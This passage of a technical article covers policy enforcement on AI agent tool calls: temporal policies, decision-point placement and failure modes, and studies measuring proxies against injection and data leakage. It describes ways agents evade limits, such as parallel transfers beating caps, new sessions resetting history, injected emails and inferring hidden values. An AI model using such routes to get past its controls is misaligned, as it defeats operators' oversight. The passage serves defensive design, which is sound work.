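Temporal conditions can also express the approval procedure for larger refunds. Suppose John's ordinary permit now stops at $200. The following policy, adapted from AWS's example about selling shares, permits a larger refund after a matching approval:

```
permit (
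  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"approve_refund"::response{
    eventResource:   resource,
    input.orderId:   context.input.orderId,
    input.amount:    context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The order number and amount must match those in the approval. The value of `approved` comes from the approval tool, not the model. This helps only if the tool waits for a supervisor, because a tool that returned true to every caller would let the agent approve its own refund.

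AWS uses the same method to check where a value came from. One sample policy permits a transfer only to an account number that a balance lookup returned in the last hour. This stops the agent from sending money to an account number it made up, but it doesn't ensure that the account is the right one. The model chooses the customer for the lookup, so a deceived agent could look up an attacker's account and then pay into it.

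InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains how this fits with Cedar. Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field in Cedar's context and fills that field from the event log before Cedar decides. The approval policy would become roughly this, with an invented name for the field:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
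  resource
)
when { context.approvedInLastHour };
```

The part of Dogwood that searches the log is therefore an information point for past events, and Cedar still makes the decision. The same refund can now get different decisions at different times, as with a classifier, but here the reason for the change is in the log, so anyone who has the log can work out in advance that the fourth refund will fail.

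The operators come from metric first-order temporal logic, whose formulas can describe the order of events (temporal), include time limits (metric) and use variables (first-order), such as an account number that must be the same in two events. InfoQ also lists an operator that counts different values, which a policy could use to require approvals from two different people. AgentCore's documentation lists only the plain `count`, and AWS warns that it may count two approvals from the same person.

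### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several tool calls in parallel. Suppose a company caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000, and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. The result depends on which events the policy adds up. In an example that InfoQ takes from AWS, a policy that sums responses misses transfers still in progress. The table assumes that this policy adds the new amount to the total of completed transfers.

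| Transfer | Completed transfers plus the new one | All requests, including the new one |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 + $2,000: allowed | $2,000: allowed |
| Second | $0 + $2,000: allowed | $4,000: allowed |
| Third | $0 + $2,000: allowed | $6,000: denied |
| Total paid | $6,000 | $4,000 |

If the agent waited for each transfer to finish, both policies would deny the third, so a tester who makes one call at a time would find no difference between them.

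This is the prepaid-token problem again. A sum of requests counts the money before the transfer finishes, as a hotel's hold does, but the amount isn't released if the transfer fails. A failed $2,000 transfer therefore uses up part of the cap until it drops out of the time window. Subtracting failed transfers from the total would be risky, because the log also records an error when a policy denies a request. An agent might then lower its total by requesting a large transfer that the gateway refuses.

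The same weakness affects a sample policy that AWS offers for single-use approvals. It permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. Two transfers that start together both satisfy this condition, because neither has completed, so one approval can cover both. Replacing "response" with "request" in the condition wouldn't fix this, because the log already includes the request under evaluation and every transfer would block itself. A separate rule that compares the number of transfer requests with the number of approvals might prevent the problem.

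AWS's sample rule requiring a one-minute pause between transfers has the same gap. AWS advises callers to wait for one action to finish before starting another that depends on it, but an enforcement point shouldn't rely on the agent to follow that advice.

### Sessions and their limits

The running total covers only one session. The client program generates the session's identifier and sends it in a header with every call. If an engine has temporal policies and a call has no identifier, the gateway returns an error, so an agent can't avoid the rules by omitting the identifier, but it can start a new session with an empty history. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is therefore not a security control against a determined caller.

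How serious this is depends on who can set the header. A language model that only writes tool calls can't change it, so if an injected email demands ten refunds, the daily limit still applies. An agent that can run its own code and send web requests may be able to choose a new identifier. John could also get a separate $1,000 allowance in each of four conversations with the agent if the client gives each conversation its own session.

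An empty history weakens some rules but not others. In a new session, a policy that requires an earlier approval blocks the refund because the log contains no approval. A cap that counts earlier refunds becomes looser because the log contains none. Missing facts have the same uneven effect on permits and forbids.

According to HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), AgentCore protects the log of past events by denying agents access to it and tying each history to a particular principal and session. If a request passes through a component outside AgentCore, that component must forward a special token to keep the request linked to its history. Temporal policies do not control calls from a gateway to an agent runtime in a different AWS account or region.

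A temporal condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours, so a company can't use one to enforce a monthly refund limit or the 90-day rule, which still needs the order date from the database. AWS also allows only 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy.

Changing a temporal policy causes another problem. When an administrator adds or updates one, AgentCore ends all active sessions that use temporal policies, because their logs no longer match the rules. The agent's next call fails, and the client has to start a new session. Suppose an agent has refunded $900 under a daily cap of $1,000, and the finance team lowers the cap to $500 at noon. The new session doesn't count the earlier $900, so the agent may refund another $500. That could bring the day's total to $1,400, above both caps.

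A firm daily limit for John therefore needs a total across all his sessions. The refund system could keep this total in its own database, place a hold before each payment and release the hold if the payment fails. An interceptor could also copy the total into the request so the policy could reject most excessive refunds early, but the database would still have to make the final check because several calls might read the same total at once.

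Companies that run Dogwood themselves have more to build. InfoQ reports that the interpreter released with the language is for testing, not production. According to the language's documentation, they need trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate from every other customer's. They also need a policy on how long to keep the log, since tool calls may contain sensitive data. AWS has since introduced a local engine for Dogwood and an agent sandbox that uses the language.

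The biggest drawback is the loss of Cedar's analysis. InfoQ reports that the solver-based tools don't support temporal conditions, which is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A policy author can no longer prove that a cap holds for every sequence of calls, and has to rely on review or testing to catch the difference between summing requests and summing responses. Evaluation can also slow down as the log grows.

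Tests on recorded traffic can find some of these errors. AWS Greenlight, a service for drafting and checking agent policies, can show which recorded calls a proposed change would block, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Such a replay would reveal the concurrency error in a transfer cap only if the recording contained parallel transfers and the replay kept their original timing.

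## Where the decision point runs and what happens when it fails

A refund gateway can send every call to a policy server across the network or evaluate the rules itself. Local evaluation avoids network delay and the risk of a broken connection, but it puts a copy of the policy on every gateway. RFC 2753 combined both approaches with an optional local decision point, while KAoS guards made decisions without consulting a server.

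### The local decision point in RFC 2753

Suppose the refund gateway has a rule of its own, which blocks refunds while the payment service is down for maintenance. The gateway notices an outage at once, whereas a central server would learn of it later. Under the procedure that Yavatkar and colleagues set out, John's $300 refund would go through four steps:

1. The gateway builds a request from the call and adds the policy elements, such as John's identity and the state of the payment service.
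2. Its local configuration lists the types of element to evaluate locally. The gateway passes these, called set A, to the local decision point, which returns a partial result, D(A). The payment service is running, so D(A) is yes.
3. The gateway sends the central decision point the request, all the policy elements (including set A) and D(A).
4. The central decision point applies its own policies to reach a decision, D(Q), combines it with D(A) and returns the result, which the gateway must enforce.

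The central server receives everything because it may overrule the local result. If a request contains no policy elements, set A is empty and the local decision point has no grounds to reject the request, so a gateway that relied only on the local result might pay a refund requested anonymously.

If D(A) is no, the gateway may refuse the refund immediately, which saves a round trip, though it still has to report the refusal. This shortcut can prevent the server from overruling the local decision. For example, if the central policy exempts urgent refunds from the maintenance rule, a gateway that stops at the local no will never apply the exemption. RFC 2753 doesn't specify how the server combines D(A) with D(Q), so the shortcut is safe only if a local no is always final.

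### Four placements

| Placement | Delay for each decision | How a policy change arrives | How old the policy can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | A network round trip plus evaluation | An administrator changes it on the server | Current, unless the gateway caches decisions |
| Sidecar, a separate process beside the program it serves | A local connection plus evaluation | The sidecar downloads it | One polling interval plus loading time, or longer if downloads fail |
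| Library inside the enforcement point | Evaluation only | The gateway reloads it from a store | From no delay to one refresh interval |
| Managed gateway | Depends on the provider | Through the provider's interface | A few seconds in AgentCore |

A company can also connect a managed gateway to its own decision point. Nirmata's *Policy Driven Authorization for AI Agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* (2026) describes an AgentCore interceptor that sends the user's identity and role, the tool's name and the arguments to Kyverno, a policy engine. The interceptor runs on AWS Lambda, a service for running short functions. AgentCore Gateway can't invoke a Lambda function inside a company's private AWS network, and a call that needs one fails with an exception, so Nirmata keeps the function outside the private network. The Kyverno server then presumably needs a publicly reachable address, so it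 has to verify who is connecting.

A policy check can still cross the network when the decision point runs as a sidecar. *OPA server as a sidecar* describes a set-up for the Gloo gateway in which OPA runs beside the gateway's authorization service. The gateway still has to contact that service, which may be on another machine.

Some agent gateways now embed the engine. Affinidi's *OPA policies* describes a gateway that contains regorus, a Rego interpreter written in Rust, so it needs no separate OPA server. An edited policy applies from the next request. A gateway from the Agentic Community evaluates Cedar policies itself and reloads them at a set interval, which is 30 (probably seconds) in its sample configuration. An embedded engine keeps working when the network fails, provided the gateway already has the facts it needs. If the engine crashes, the gateway may crash too, which also stops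 the agent's calls unless it has another route to the tools.

### The delay over 40 tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, one at a time, and the gateway checks each call once. In its own benchmarks, Microsoft found that policy evaluation in its toolkit added less than 1 millisecond per call for typical rule sets. The table uses 1 millisecond as the upper limit and adds assumed network times of 1 millisecond within a data centre and 80 milliseconds between distant regions.

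| Decision point | Time per call | Total for 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded in the gateway | Up to 1 ms | Up to 0.04 seconds |
| Remote, in the same data centre | Up to 2 ms | Up to 0.08 seconds |
| Remote, in a distant region | Up to 81 ms | Up to 3.24 seconds |

If the model takes three seconds to compose each call, the agent spends two minutes composing calls, and even the distant server adds less than 3 percent to that time. The network affects the delay far more than the choice of policy engine does, because Cedar was less than a millisecond faster per decision than Rego in a benchmark by Cedar's developers. If the decision point also had to query a distant order database, the network time for those calls would roughly double.

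For tool calls, avoiding a connection that could fail is a better reason to embed the engine than speed, which is a weak one.

### How OPA gets its policies

An operator who runs OPA as a sidecar or a server needs a way to update many copies of it. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes the mechanism:

1. An administrator packs the Rego files and any data, such as a list of supervisors, into a compressed archive called a bundle, and can sign it.
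2. Each copy of OPA requests the bundle from a web server at intervals, which the sample configuration sets between 10 and 20 seconds. The request identifies the version OPA already has, so the server can reply that nothing has changed.
3. OPA downloads a new bundle. If the operator has configured a key, OPA checks the signature, the list of files and a hash of each file.
4. If the checks succeed, OPA activates the bundle without restarting. If they fail, it keeps the old bundle and reports the error.

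If the finance team cuts John's limit from $500 to $200 just after a gateway's copy of OPA has polled, that gateway may keep allowing $300 refunds for another 20 seconds, plus the time to download and activate the bundle. Another gateway may apply the new limit sooner, so one may briefly allow a refund that the other denies. Long polling shortens the delay because the server holds OPA's request open and answers as soon as it has an update.

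OPA can save the active bundle to disk and load it after a restart, which helps if the web server is down at that moment. Without a saved copy, OPA starts with no refund policy, so the gateway has to refuse refunds until a bundle arrives.

The signature protects the bundle's contents but doesn't show that the bundle is current, because OPA ignores the time of signing. Someone who controlled the web server could serve last month's bundle, with John's $500 limit, and OPA would accept it as long as the company had not changed its key.

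Separate teams can publish separate bundles, but OPA doesn't guarantee the order in which they load. If the finance team adds a new permission and the legal team adds a prohibition to limit it, the permission may take effect first. The OPA project recommends combining policies centrally where possible.

### Status reports and decision logs

A company running forty copies of OPA needs to know which policy each one is using. Open Policy Agent's *Managing OPA* introduced status reports for this purpose in 2018. According to Open Policy Agent, a report contains the active revision and the times of the last successful request, download and activation. A recent download without an activation suggests that a new bundle arrived but did not load. OPA also sends a report with details of the error when a download or activation fails. If the whole machine is down, no report arrives, so the company also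 needs an alarm for missing reports.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) logs its decisions in memory and periodically uploads them in compressed batches. OPA's *Decision Logs* explains that if the log server returns an error, OPA puts the last batch back in the queue and waits longer after each failure before retrying.

Affinidi's gateway logs more about the policy. Each change to the Rego code creates a new version with a SHA-256 hash, a short value computed from the policy's scope and code. The audit record of a decision includes that hash. If John disputes a refusal from March, an auditor can find the rules that applied, even if somebody has edited them since.

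### When the decision point does not respond

The keep-alive messages in COPS follow a timer that the decision point sets when the connection opens. The router sends one at a random moment between a quarter and three-quarters of that period, and the decision point echoes it. If either side receives nothing for a full period, it should consider the connection lost. According to Durham and colleagues, the router should then act as follows:

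1. It tries the primary decision point again, then any backups, until one accepts the connection.
2. Meanwhile it makes decisions locally, and may reuse earlier decisions for a limited time.
3. After reconnecting, it reports requests that it admitted locally and any that ended during the outage.
4. If the decision point asks for a full update, the router sends all its open requests again.

If the router has connected to a backup, the backup sends it back to the primary when the primary recovers.

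Local decisions are a compromise between stopping all traffic and admitting all of it. A refund gateway could similarly allow refunds up to $50 during an outage and hold the rest. The decision point can't withdraw a refund after the gateway reconnects, as it could with a reservation, so the company should set the local limit at an amount it can afford to lose and also cap the number of refunds.

Most newer systems offer a simpler choice between failing closed, which means refusing requests when they can't get a decision, and failing open, which means letting them through. Envoy, an open-source proxy that can consult an external authorization service, fails closed by default, but an operator can make it fail open with the `failure_mode_allow` setting. The setting also applies when the service returns a server error, so a request that crashes the policy evaluator would get through.

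Kubernetes has a similar setting, `failurePolicy`, for admission webhooks, web services that check a proposed change to a cluster before Kubernetes stores it. If the webhook fails or times out, Kubernetes rejects the change when the setting is `Fail`, the default in the current version, and accepts it when the setting is `Ignore`.

Failing open keeps the business running, but it gives an attacker a reason to attack the decision point. For example, an injected email could make an agent send thousands of calls to overload the server and then request a $700 refund. If the system fails closed, the same attack blocks John's legitimate refunds, but the attacker gets no refund either. Failing closed is therefore the better default for any tool that moves money or deletes data, while failing open is reasonable for a tool that looks up opening hours.

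Failing closed can also block repairs to the decision point itself. If a Kubernetes webhook set to `Fail` checks the changes needed to restart its own server, a crash may leave the cluster unable to restart it. A company would have the same problem if it could fix the decision point only through an agent whose tool calls needed that decision point's approval.

Long timeouts make an outage worse. Kubernetes waits ten seconds for a webhook by default. If a tool gateway waited as long for a dead decision point, an agent that made its 40 calls one at a time would spend 400 seconds waiting for refusals. Microsoft warns that agents may retry aggressively when a tool server returns errors, and that MCP has no circuit breaker. A circuit breaker stops sending requests to a failing service. A gateway could include one, so that after a few timeouts it refuses calls immediately and tests the connection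 in the background.

Baran cites guidance from the industry group CoSAI that requires enforcement gateways for highly capable agents to fail closed and to have a planned fallback, such as handing the work to a person or stopping the agent. The enforcement point still has to tell the agent that the policy check could not be completed, or the agent may wrongly tell a customer that a refund broke a rule.

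### Outdated policies, failed evaluations and lost logs

A copy of OPA that can't reach its bundle server keeps making decisions from the last bundle it loaded, so an outage there doesn't stop refunds. But OPA misses any changes made during the outage. If finance raised John's refund limit, the gateway rejects some valid refunds and somebody complains, whereas if finance lowered it, the gateway pays refunds above the new limit, perhaps without anyone noticing.

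A sensible compromise is to keep using the current policy after a failed download, but only up to a maximum age. Refusing every call after one failed download would be excessive, since the policy has probably not changed. The gateway could, for example, rely on an unrefreshed policy for an hour, then refuse refunds while still allowing lookups. OPA's status reports contain the times needed for such a rule, but the company would have to build the rule itself.

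During an evaluation error, unlike an outage, the decision point is running and may still return an answer. In both Rego and Cedar, a request can be permitted because the rule prohibiting it failed to evaluate, and a gateway that uses only the decision cannot detect the error. If the gateway does receive the error, refusing the request is safer for the same reasons as in an outage. AWS's *Errors* lists code 403 for a refusal by the policy engine and 500 for an internal failure, and an agent can use the difference to decide whether to retry.

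In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, Jinno describes attaching a policy engine to an existing AgentCore gateway. A request for the list of tools then returned an error message that policy evaluation had failed. Jinno first took this internal failure for an ordinary refusal, then noticed that the error type was different.

The fourth failure affects the record of a decision, not the decision itself. OPA uploads log entries after it replies, so a broken log server doesn't delay a refund. The entries wait in a memory buffer. *package logs*, a reference page for an older version of OPA, lists settings that limit the buffer's size and the number of decisions it accepts per second. If an entry takes one kilobyte, a one-megabyte buffer holds about a thousand decisions, or 40 calls from each of 25 agents. OPA loses records if the outage continues after the buffer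 fills, or if OPA crashes before uploading them.

If the law or an auditor requires a complete record, the gateway should save each log entry to its own disk before it forwards the call, and refuse the call if the disk is full. The central log server can then be down for hours without stopping refunds or losing entries, as long as the disk doesn't fail.

### What agent gateways do when policy fails

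The documented behaviour depends on what has failed, even within one product. The table covers AgentCore, Affinidi's gateway and the hook that Baran describes for LiteLLM, a proxy for calls to language models and tools.

| Product | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | The policy engine can't use the customer's encryption key | It denies every request |
| AgentCore | The interceptor is in a private network | The call fails with an exception |
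| Affinidi | A policy that one gateway refers to no longer exists | It denies the traffic that the policy covered |
| Affinidi | Somebody disables or deletes a policy enforced on every gateway, or it no longer compiles | Every gateway denies the matching traffic |
| Affinidi | Somebody disables all the policies attached to one tool | This check allows the call |
| LiteLLM with the hook | The hook can't reach the decision point | The call fails |

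AgentCore customers may encrypt their policies with a key that they control, and losing access to that key can cause a lasting closed failure. AWS's *Encrypt your AgentCore policy engine with a customer-managed KMS key* warns that an incorrect change to the key's permissions causes AgentCore to deny all authorization requests. Correcting the permissions ends the outage. If somebody deletes the key, however, the policies are permanently unreadable, and the company has to create a new policy engine because an existing one can't switch keys. The company therefore needs to keep a copy of its policies elsewhere. AWS also recommends an emergency procedure that gives privileged users access when the policy service is unavailable.

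Disabling a policy in Affinidi's interface can block traffic or let it through, depending on where the policy applies. If an administrator disables a policy that applies to every gateway, traffic stops. If she disables the only policy attached to the refund tool, the tool-level check disappears and the call goes through unless a broader policy blocks it. The tool-level check also allows every call if nobody has attached any policies or set a default one.

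### Log-only modes

AgentCore's log-only mode has two separate switches, and both use the value `LOG_ONLY`. One covers the whole policy engine and the other a single policy. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the engine's setting takes precedence:

| Engine setting | Policy set to `ACTIVE` | Policy set to `LOG_ONLY` |
|---|---|---|
| `ENFORCE` | Can block a call | Logged only |
| `LOG_ONLY` | Logged only | Logged only |

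An administrator who looks only at the list of policies may see a refund limit marked `ACTIVE` while the gateway allows every refund. To confirm that a limit works, somebody has to check the gateway's configuration or try a forbidden call on a test system.

Switching one policy to `LOG_ONLY` can loosen or tighten access. Switching a forbid policy may let through calls it used to block. If the switched policy is the only permit policy for a refund tool, default deny blocks every refund.

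For each logged policy, AgentCore counts the requests whose outcome would have changed if the policy had been active. If the count stays at zero, AWS treats that as a sign that activating the policy won't block current traffic. The count only covers activating that policy by itself, because AgentCore compares each logged policy with the active ones and ignores the other logged ones.

Suppose John's limit is $500, and the company is testing a permit for refunds up to $1,000 and a forbid on refunds above $800. The forbid's count stays at zero because the active policies already refuse a $900 refund. If the company activates the permit first, the $900 refund succeeds until the company also activates the forbid. A team should test policies that depend on each other in the order it plans to activate them.

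Affinidi offers a similar monitor mode for policies that apply to every gateway. This mode records what the policy would have decided and never blocks a request. Affinidi's gateway can also test an unsaved draft policy against a sample request in a separate engine, so an administrator can try the $700 refund without sending a real call.

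## What tests of enforcement at the tool boundary found

A log-only run doesn't show whether the agent would have found a permitted way to finish its work after a refusal, or whether protected data reached the agent through calls the policy allowed. Answering those questions requires running the same tasks with and without enforcement, and several teams published such experiments in 2025 and 2026. The most detailed is by Millstone and colleagues, who work for the software company Redpanda Data and built the product underlying the prototype they tested.

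### Narrowing requests and filtering responses

A refund agent may need a customer's address but not the card number in the same record. If the decision point can only permit or deny the lookup, permitting it exposes the card number and denying it withholds the address. The Redpanda proxy can return part of the record. It handles a call in six steps:

1. A connector, written for one backend, translates the call into the agent, action, resource and fields that the policies refer to.
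2. Cedar evaluates the policies. If the decision is Deny, the agent gets an error without a reason and the backend receives nothing.
3. The proxy narrows the request. It can add a condition to a search, such as limiting it to one team's customers, and lower the number of records requested.
4. The backend runs the narrowed request.
5. The proxy drops any record that a policy excludes, removes fields, masks values and searches the remaining text for patterns such as passwords.
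6. The agent receives what is left.

Cedar itself returns only Allow or Deny, so the other instructions are in annotations, which are labels on a policy that don't affect Cedar's decision. A policy for the customer lookup could look like this:

```
@transform("allow_with_field_strip")
@field_group("contact")
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"get",
  resource is Customer
);
```

The proxy reads the annotations of every permit that matched, and in this case returns only the fields in the "contact" group. The annotations serve the same purpose as obligations in XACML. The same team defined the annotations and wrote the proxy, so there is no dispute about what they mean.

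Policies come in two tiers. The data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy can narrow this for one agent. For a search, the proxy combines them as follows:

```
search sent      =  agent's search AND owner's conditions AND agent policy's conditions
record limit     =  the smallest limit that applies
fields returned  =  owner's permitted fields ∩ agent policy's permitted fields
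```

Each operation can only reduce what the agent gets. Millstone and colleagues prove that adding such a restriction never widens access and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. The proof assumes, among other things, that the backend applies the combined search correctly. The guarantee is weaker for pattern masking, since a pattern can miss a password in an unexpected form. An extra permit in the owner's tier can still widen access, as in any Cedar policy.

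The proxy has to know a response's structure to filter it. MCP lets a tool declare the structure of its output, but Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 100 popular open-source servers in which only 234 of 1,856 tools did so. For most tools, a company would have to describe the structure itself and update the description whenever the output changed.

A warning that records are missing keeps the agent from treating a filtered result as complete, but it also reveals that hidden records exist.

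### The Redpanda experiment

The agents worked on 71 tasks in imitation versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Millstone and colleagues planned to run every task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and safeguards, for a total of 3,621 trials.

The main comparison uses eight of those combinations, with 852 planned trials on each side. In all of them, the agent's prompt contained six rules for handling data. On one side the agent called the backends directly, and on the other it went through the proxy. Three measures matter most:

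- **Trace failure** means that the records of a trial show at least one of three events: protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the backend completed a forbidden change.
- **Task fulfilled** means that a language model acting as judge found that the agent did the job, even if the policy forbade it.
- **Safe-useful** means that the agent finished the permitted work using the expected tools, without a trace failure and without revealing a protected fact in other words.

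| Outcome | No data rules, no proxy | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt cut exact disclosures from 27.5 to 3.7 percent. But protected data still reached the agent in more than half of the trials, and keeping it secret then depended on the model.

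The 71 tasks form 35 groups of related scenarios, and the raw percentages give larger groups more weight. Of these groups, 23 contain a single task and the largest contains 12. For their main estimate, Millstone and colleagues compared each task with and without the proxy, averaged the differences within each group and weighted the groups equally. By this method, the proxy reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The interval is wide because there are only 35 groups, and it doesn't apply to the raw drop of 57.4 points.

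Fulfilled tasks can fall while safe-useful ones rise because the first measure also counts forbidden work. Out of 100 tasks, agents without the proxy finished about 79, but only 22 safely. Agents behind the proxy finished about 61, 59 of them safely. With each group weighted equally, safe-useful completion rose by 21.8 points (interval 9.5 to 35.2). A second judge's ratings gave a rise of 19.1 points (interval 6.9 to 32.2). The fall in fulfilled tasks is unweighted and has no interval.

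The test's design accounts for part of that fall. The policies required the proxy to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval. The prototype can hold a call but never resumes it, so even a perfect agent could have fulfilled only 59 tasks, or 83 percent. The fulfillment rate was 71.7 percent on the 54 tasks where the policies called for a narrowed request or a filtered response, and 90.0 percent on the five that needed no change. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that five tasks are too few to estimate how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

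In a separate test, they added the proxy's functions to an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in stages:

| Functions in use | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe-useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials, narrowed searches and record filtering | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| The above and field removal | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| The above, value masking and limits on writing | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| The above and pattern masking | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

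More than half of the first stage's trials had a trace failure, even though that stage already does more than permit or deny. Access control at the level of whole records could not hide a sensitive field in a record the agent was allowed to read.

For 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played a hostile user who could adapt its requests over up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the proxy and in 2 of 227 with it. In another arm, a model reviewed the agent's messages and there was no proxy. The trace-failure rate was 58.6 percent, because the reviewer saw each message only after the tools had returned data or made changes.

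A fault in the imitation backends affected the combined searches in 116 trials of the main comparison, but excluding those trials lowers the estimate only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. No person checked the judges' verdicts, which agreed on task fulfilment in 87.2 percent of the trials. The proxy makes no extra model calls, but the study does not report how much delay it adds.

The team also has a commercial interest in the result, and it chose the tasks and wrote the policies itself. It released the transcripts and analysis code, so outsiders can recompute the tables without running a model, but recomputing them doesn't show how the proxy would perform on tasks chosen by someone else.

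### Protected values inferred from permitted data

In 4 of the 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the final answer contained an exact protected value that the proxy had kept from the agent. The agents had inferred these values from information the policies left visible. In another trial, an agent ran searches that depended on a hidden field and learned something about its contents from the number of matches. The trace measure missed this case because no exact value appeared.

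Removing a field ensures only that its value is absent from one response. To limit what an agent can infer from many responses together, a proxy could round its counts, withhold results about very small groups or cap the number of related searches. Millstone and colleagues suggest such defences but did not test any. The weakness affects secrecy but not limits on actions.

### How much of a written policy fits into Cedar

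Redpanda's researchers supplied their own policies, whereas *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, a June 2026 study from the company Sondera, tested whether language models could produce Cedar policies from a written document. The study used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier produced 88 written rules for these tasks, using GPT-5.2 for the first draft, and had programmed checks for 23 of them by hand.

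The generated Cedar policies cover more of the 88 rules than the 23 hand-written checks do, but the study's main text doesn't include the exact share. Of the rules it lists as having blocked at least one call, 15 came from the written policy and 14 from the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server, which Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed into Cedar. The list would omit any rule that never blocked a call, and one written rule may need several Cedar policies, so 15 out of 88 is only a rough estimate of the share.

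Cedar can deny a tool call but can't control what the agent says, so it can't enforce a rule about conversation alone. It also keeps no history, which makes rules about the order of actions hard to enforce, and the study leaves those to future work. Some of the rules that blocked calls do depend on earlier events, such as one against repeating a write, but the test program presumably supplied those facts with each request.

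The researchers replayed recorded runs and counted those in which Cedar would have denied at least one call. In 49 of these runs, prompts tried to manipulate an agent that already had the hand-written checks. Cedar would have denied a call in 42 of the 49, and in the other seven the agent did not try to write to a record.

The results on ordinary tasks are harder to interpret. Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 runs that contained a write, which the study counts as policy violations. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate who the patient is and to get confirmation before writing. If the benchmark gave the agent nobody to ask, every write would break the confirmation rule, even a harmless one.

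A recorded agent also can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again. The study did not measure false refusals or lost work, but it reports from field testing that overly narrow policies can lead developers to turn enforcement off.

### The cost of stricter rules

In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured false refusals without a language model. Scripts replayed sequences of calls to simulated tools for files, shell commands, web requests and storage. A program turned 20 percent of eligible calls into misuse, such as deleting files outside the permitted folder, and added faults such as timeouts. The tests covered every combination of five task sets, five policy levels, three fault levels and three random seeds, for a total of 225 runs.

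| Policy level | Misuse blocked | Harmless calls refused | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Checks on the form of arguments | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Lists of allowed and denied tools added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Limits on argument values and budgets added | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Approvals and redaction added | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The lists of tools blocked no misuse, presumably because the misuse went through tools the tasks needed. Red Hat's example gateway relies on such lists. Limits on argument values, like John's $500 limit, accounted for most of the benefit. The further gain at the last level was not statistically significant.

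If refusals were random, a false-refusal rate of 6.7 percent would give a task with ten harmless calls only an even chance of avoiding any refusal. A script fails when a call is refused, whereas an agent might find another way. Blocking a call that the program had corrupted probably also left the task unfinished, so the fall in completed tasks may overstate how much enforcement would hinder an agent.

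The study's detector for secrets in tool output caught 87.5 percent of the planted secrets, but only about one in six of its alarms was correct, so pattern matching can remove a lot of harmless text. The study doesn't isolate the delay that the policy check adds. The 95th-percentile call time fell from 14.65 to 7.04 milliseconds under the strictest policy because refused calls ended early.

In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) tested live agents with a different kind of policy check, in which each call must include a purpose from a fixed list. The policy engine, which uses its own policy language, then checks seven conditions, including whether the agent has completed required earlier steps and where sensitive arguments came from. If all seven hold, it issues a signed token, which a gateway verifies before forwarding the call. In the sample banking policy, a token is valid for one payment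 within 30 seconds.

John's $500 limit still lets a deceived agent refund the wrong customer, and the check on arguments addresses this gap. The policy author marks the recipient as sensitive and labels each source of data as trusted or untrusted. The engine refuses the refund if the recipient appears only in an injected email, but can allow it if the recipient also appears in the user's instructions.

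Suresh and Gao used two public collections of tasks with injected instructions, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which gave 949 and 1,054 attacked cases.

| Test | Successful attacks without the system | With the system | Loss in completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
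| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

The last column is the closest the study comes to a false-refusal rate for these benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single run, so the effect of chance is unknown. Some of the remaining attacks used an argument or data field that the policy author had not labelled, and others aimed only to change what the agent wrote. Tokens added negligible delay, taking a median of 67 microseconds to issue and 80 to verify.

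False refusals could do lasting harm in this system, because every refusal also lowers the agent's trust score. By default the score starts at 0.8, and the sample banking policy requires at least 0.8 for a payment. With *t* as the score, the rules are:

```
after a refusal or other anomaly:  t becomes t × (1 − 0.3)
after a normal action:             t becomes t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
```

One mistaken refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8. Three refusals in a row lower it to 0.274, and the system then revokes all of the agent's permissions.

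### Checks that use a language model

Some questions, such as whether a customer has really agreed to a change, are hard to settle with fixed rules. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that gives such questions to a second language model. The system first turns a company's policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer and checking eligibility. Before the agent responds to each customer message, the second model reads the conversation, finds the first step the agent has not completed and instructs the agent to do it.

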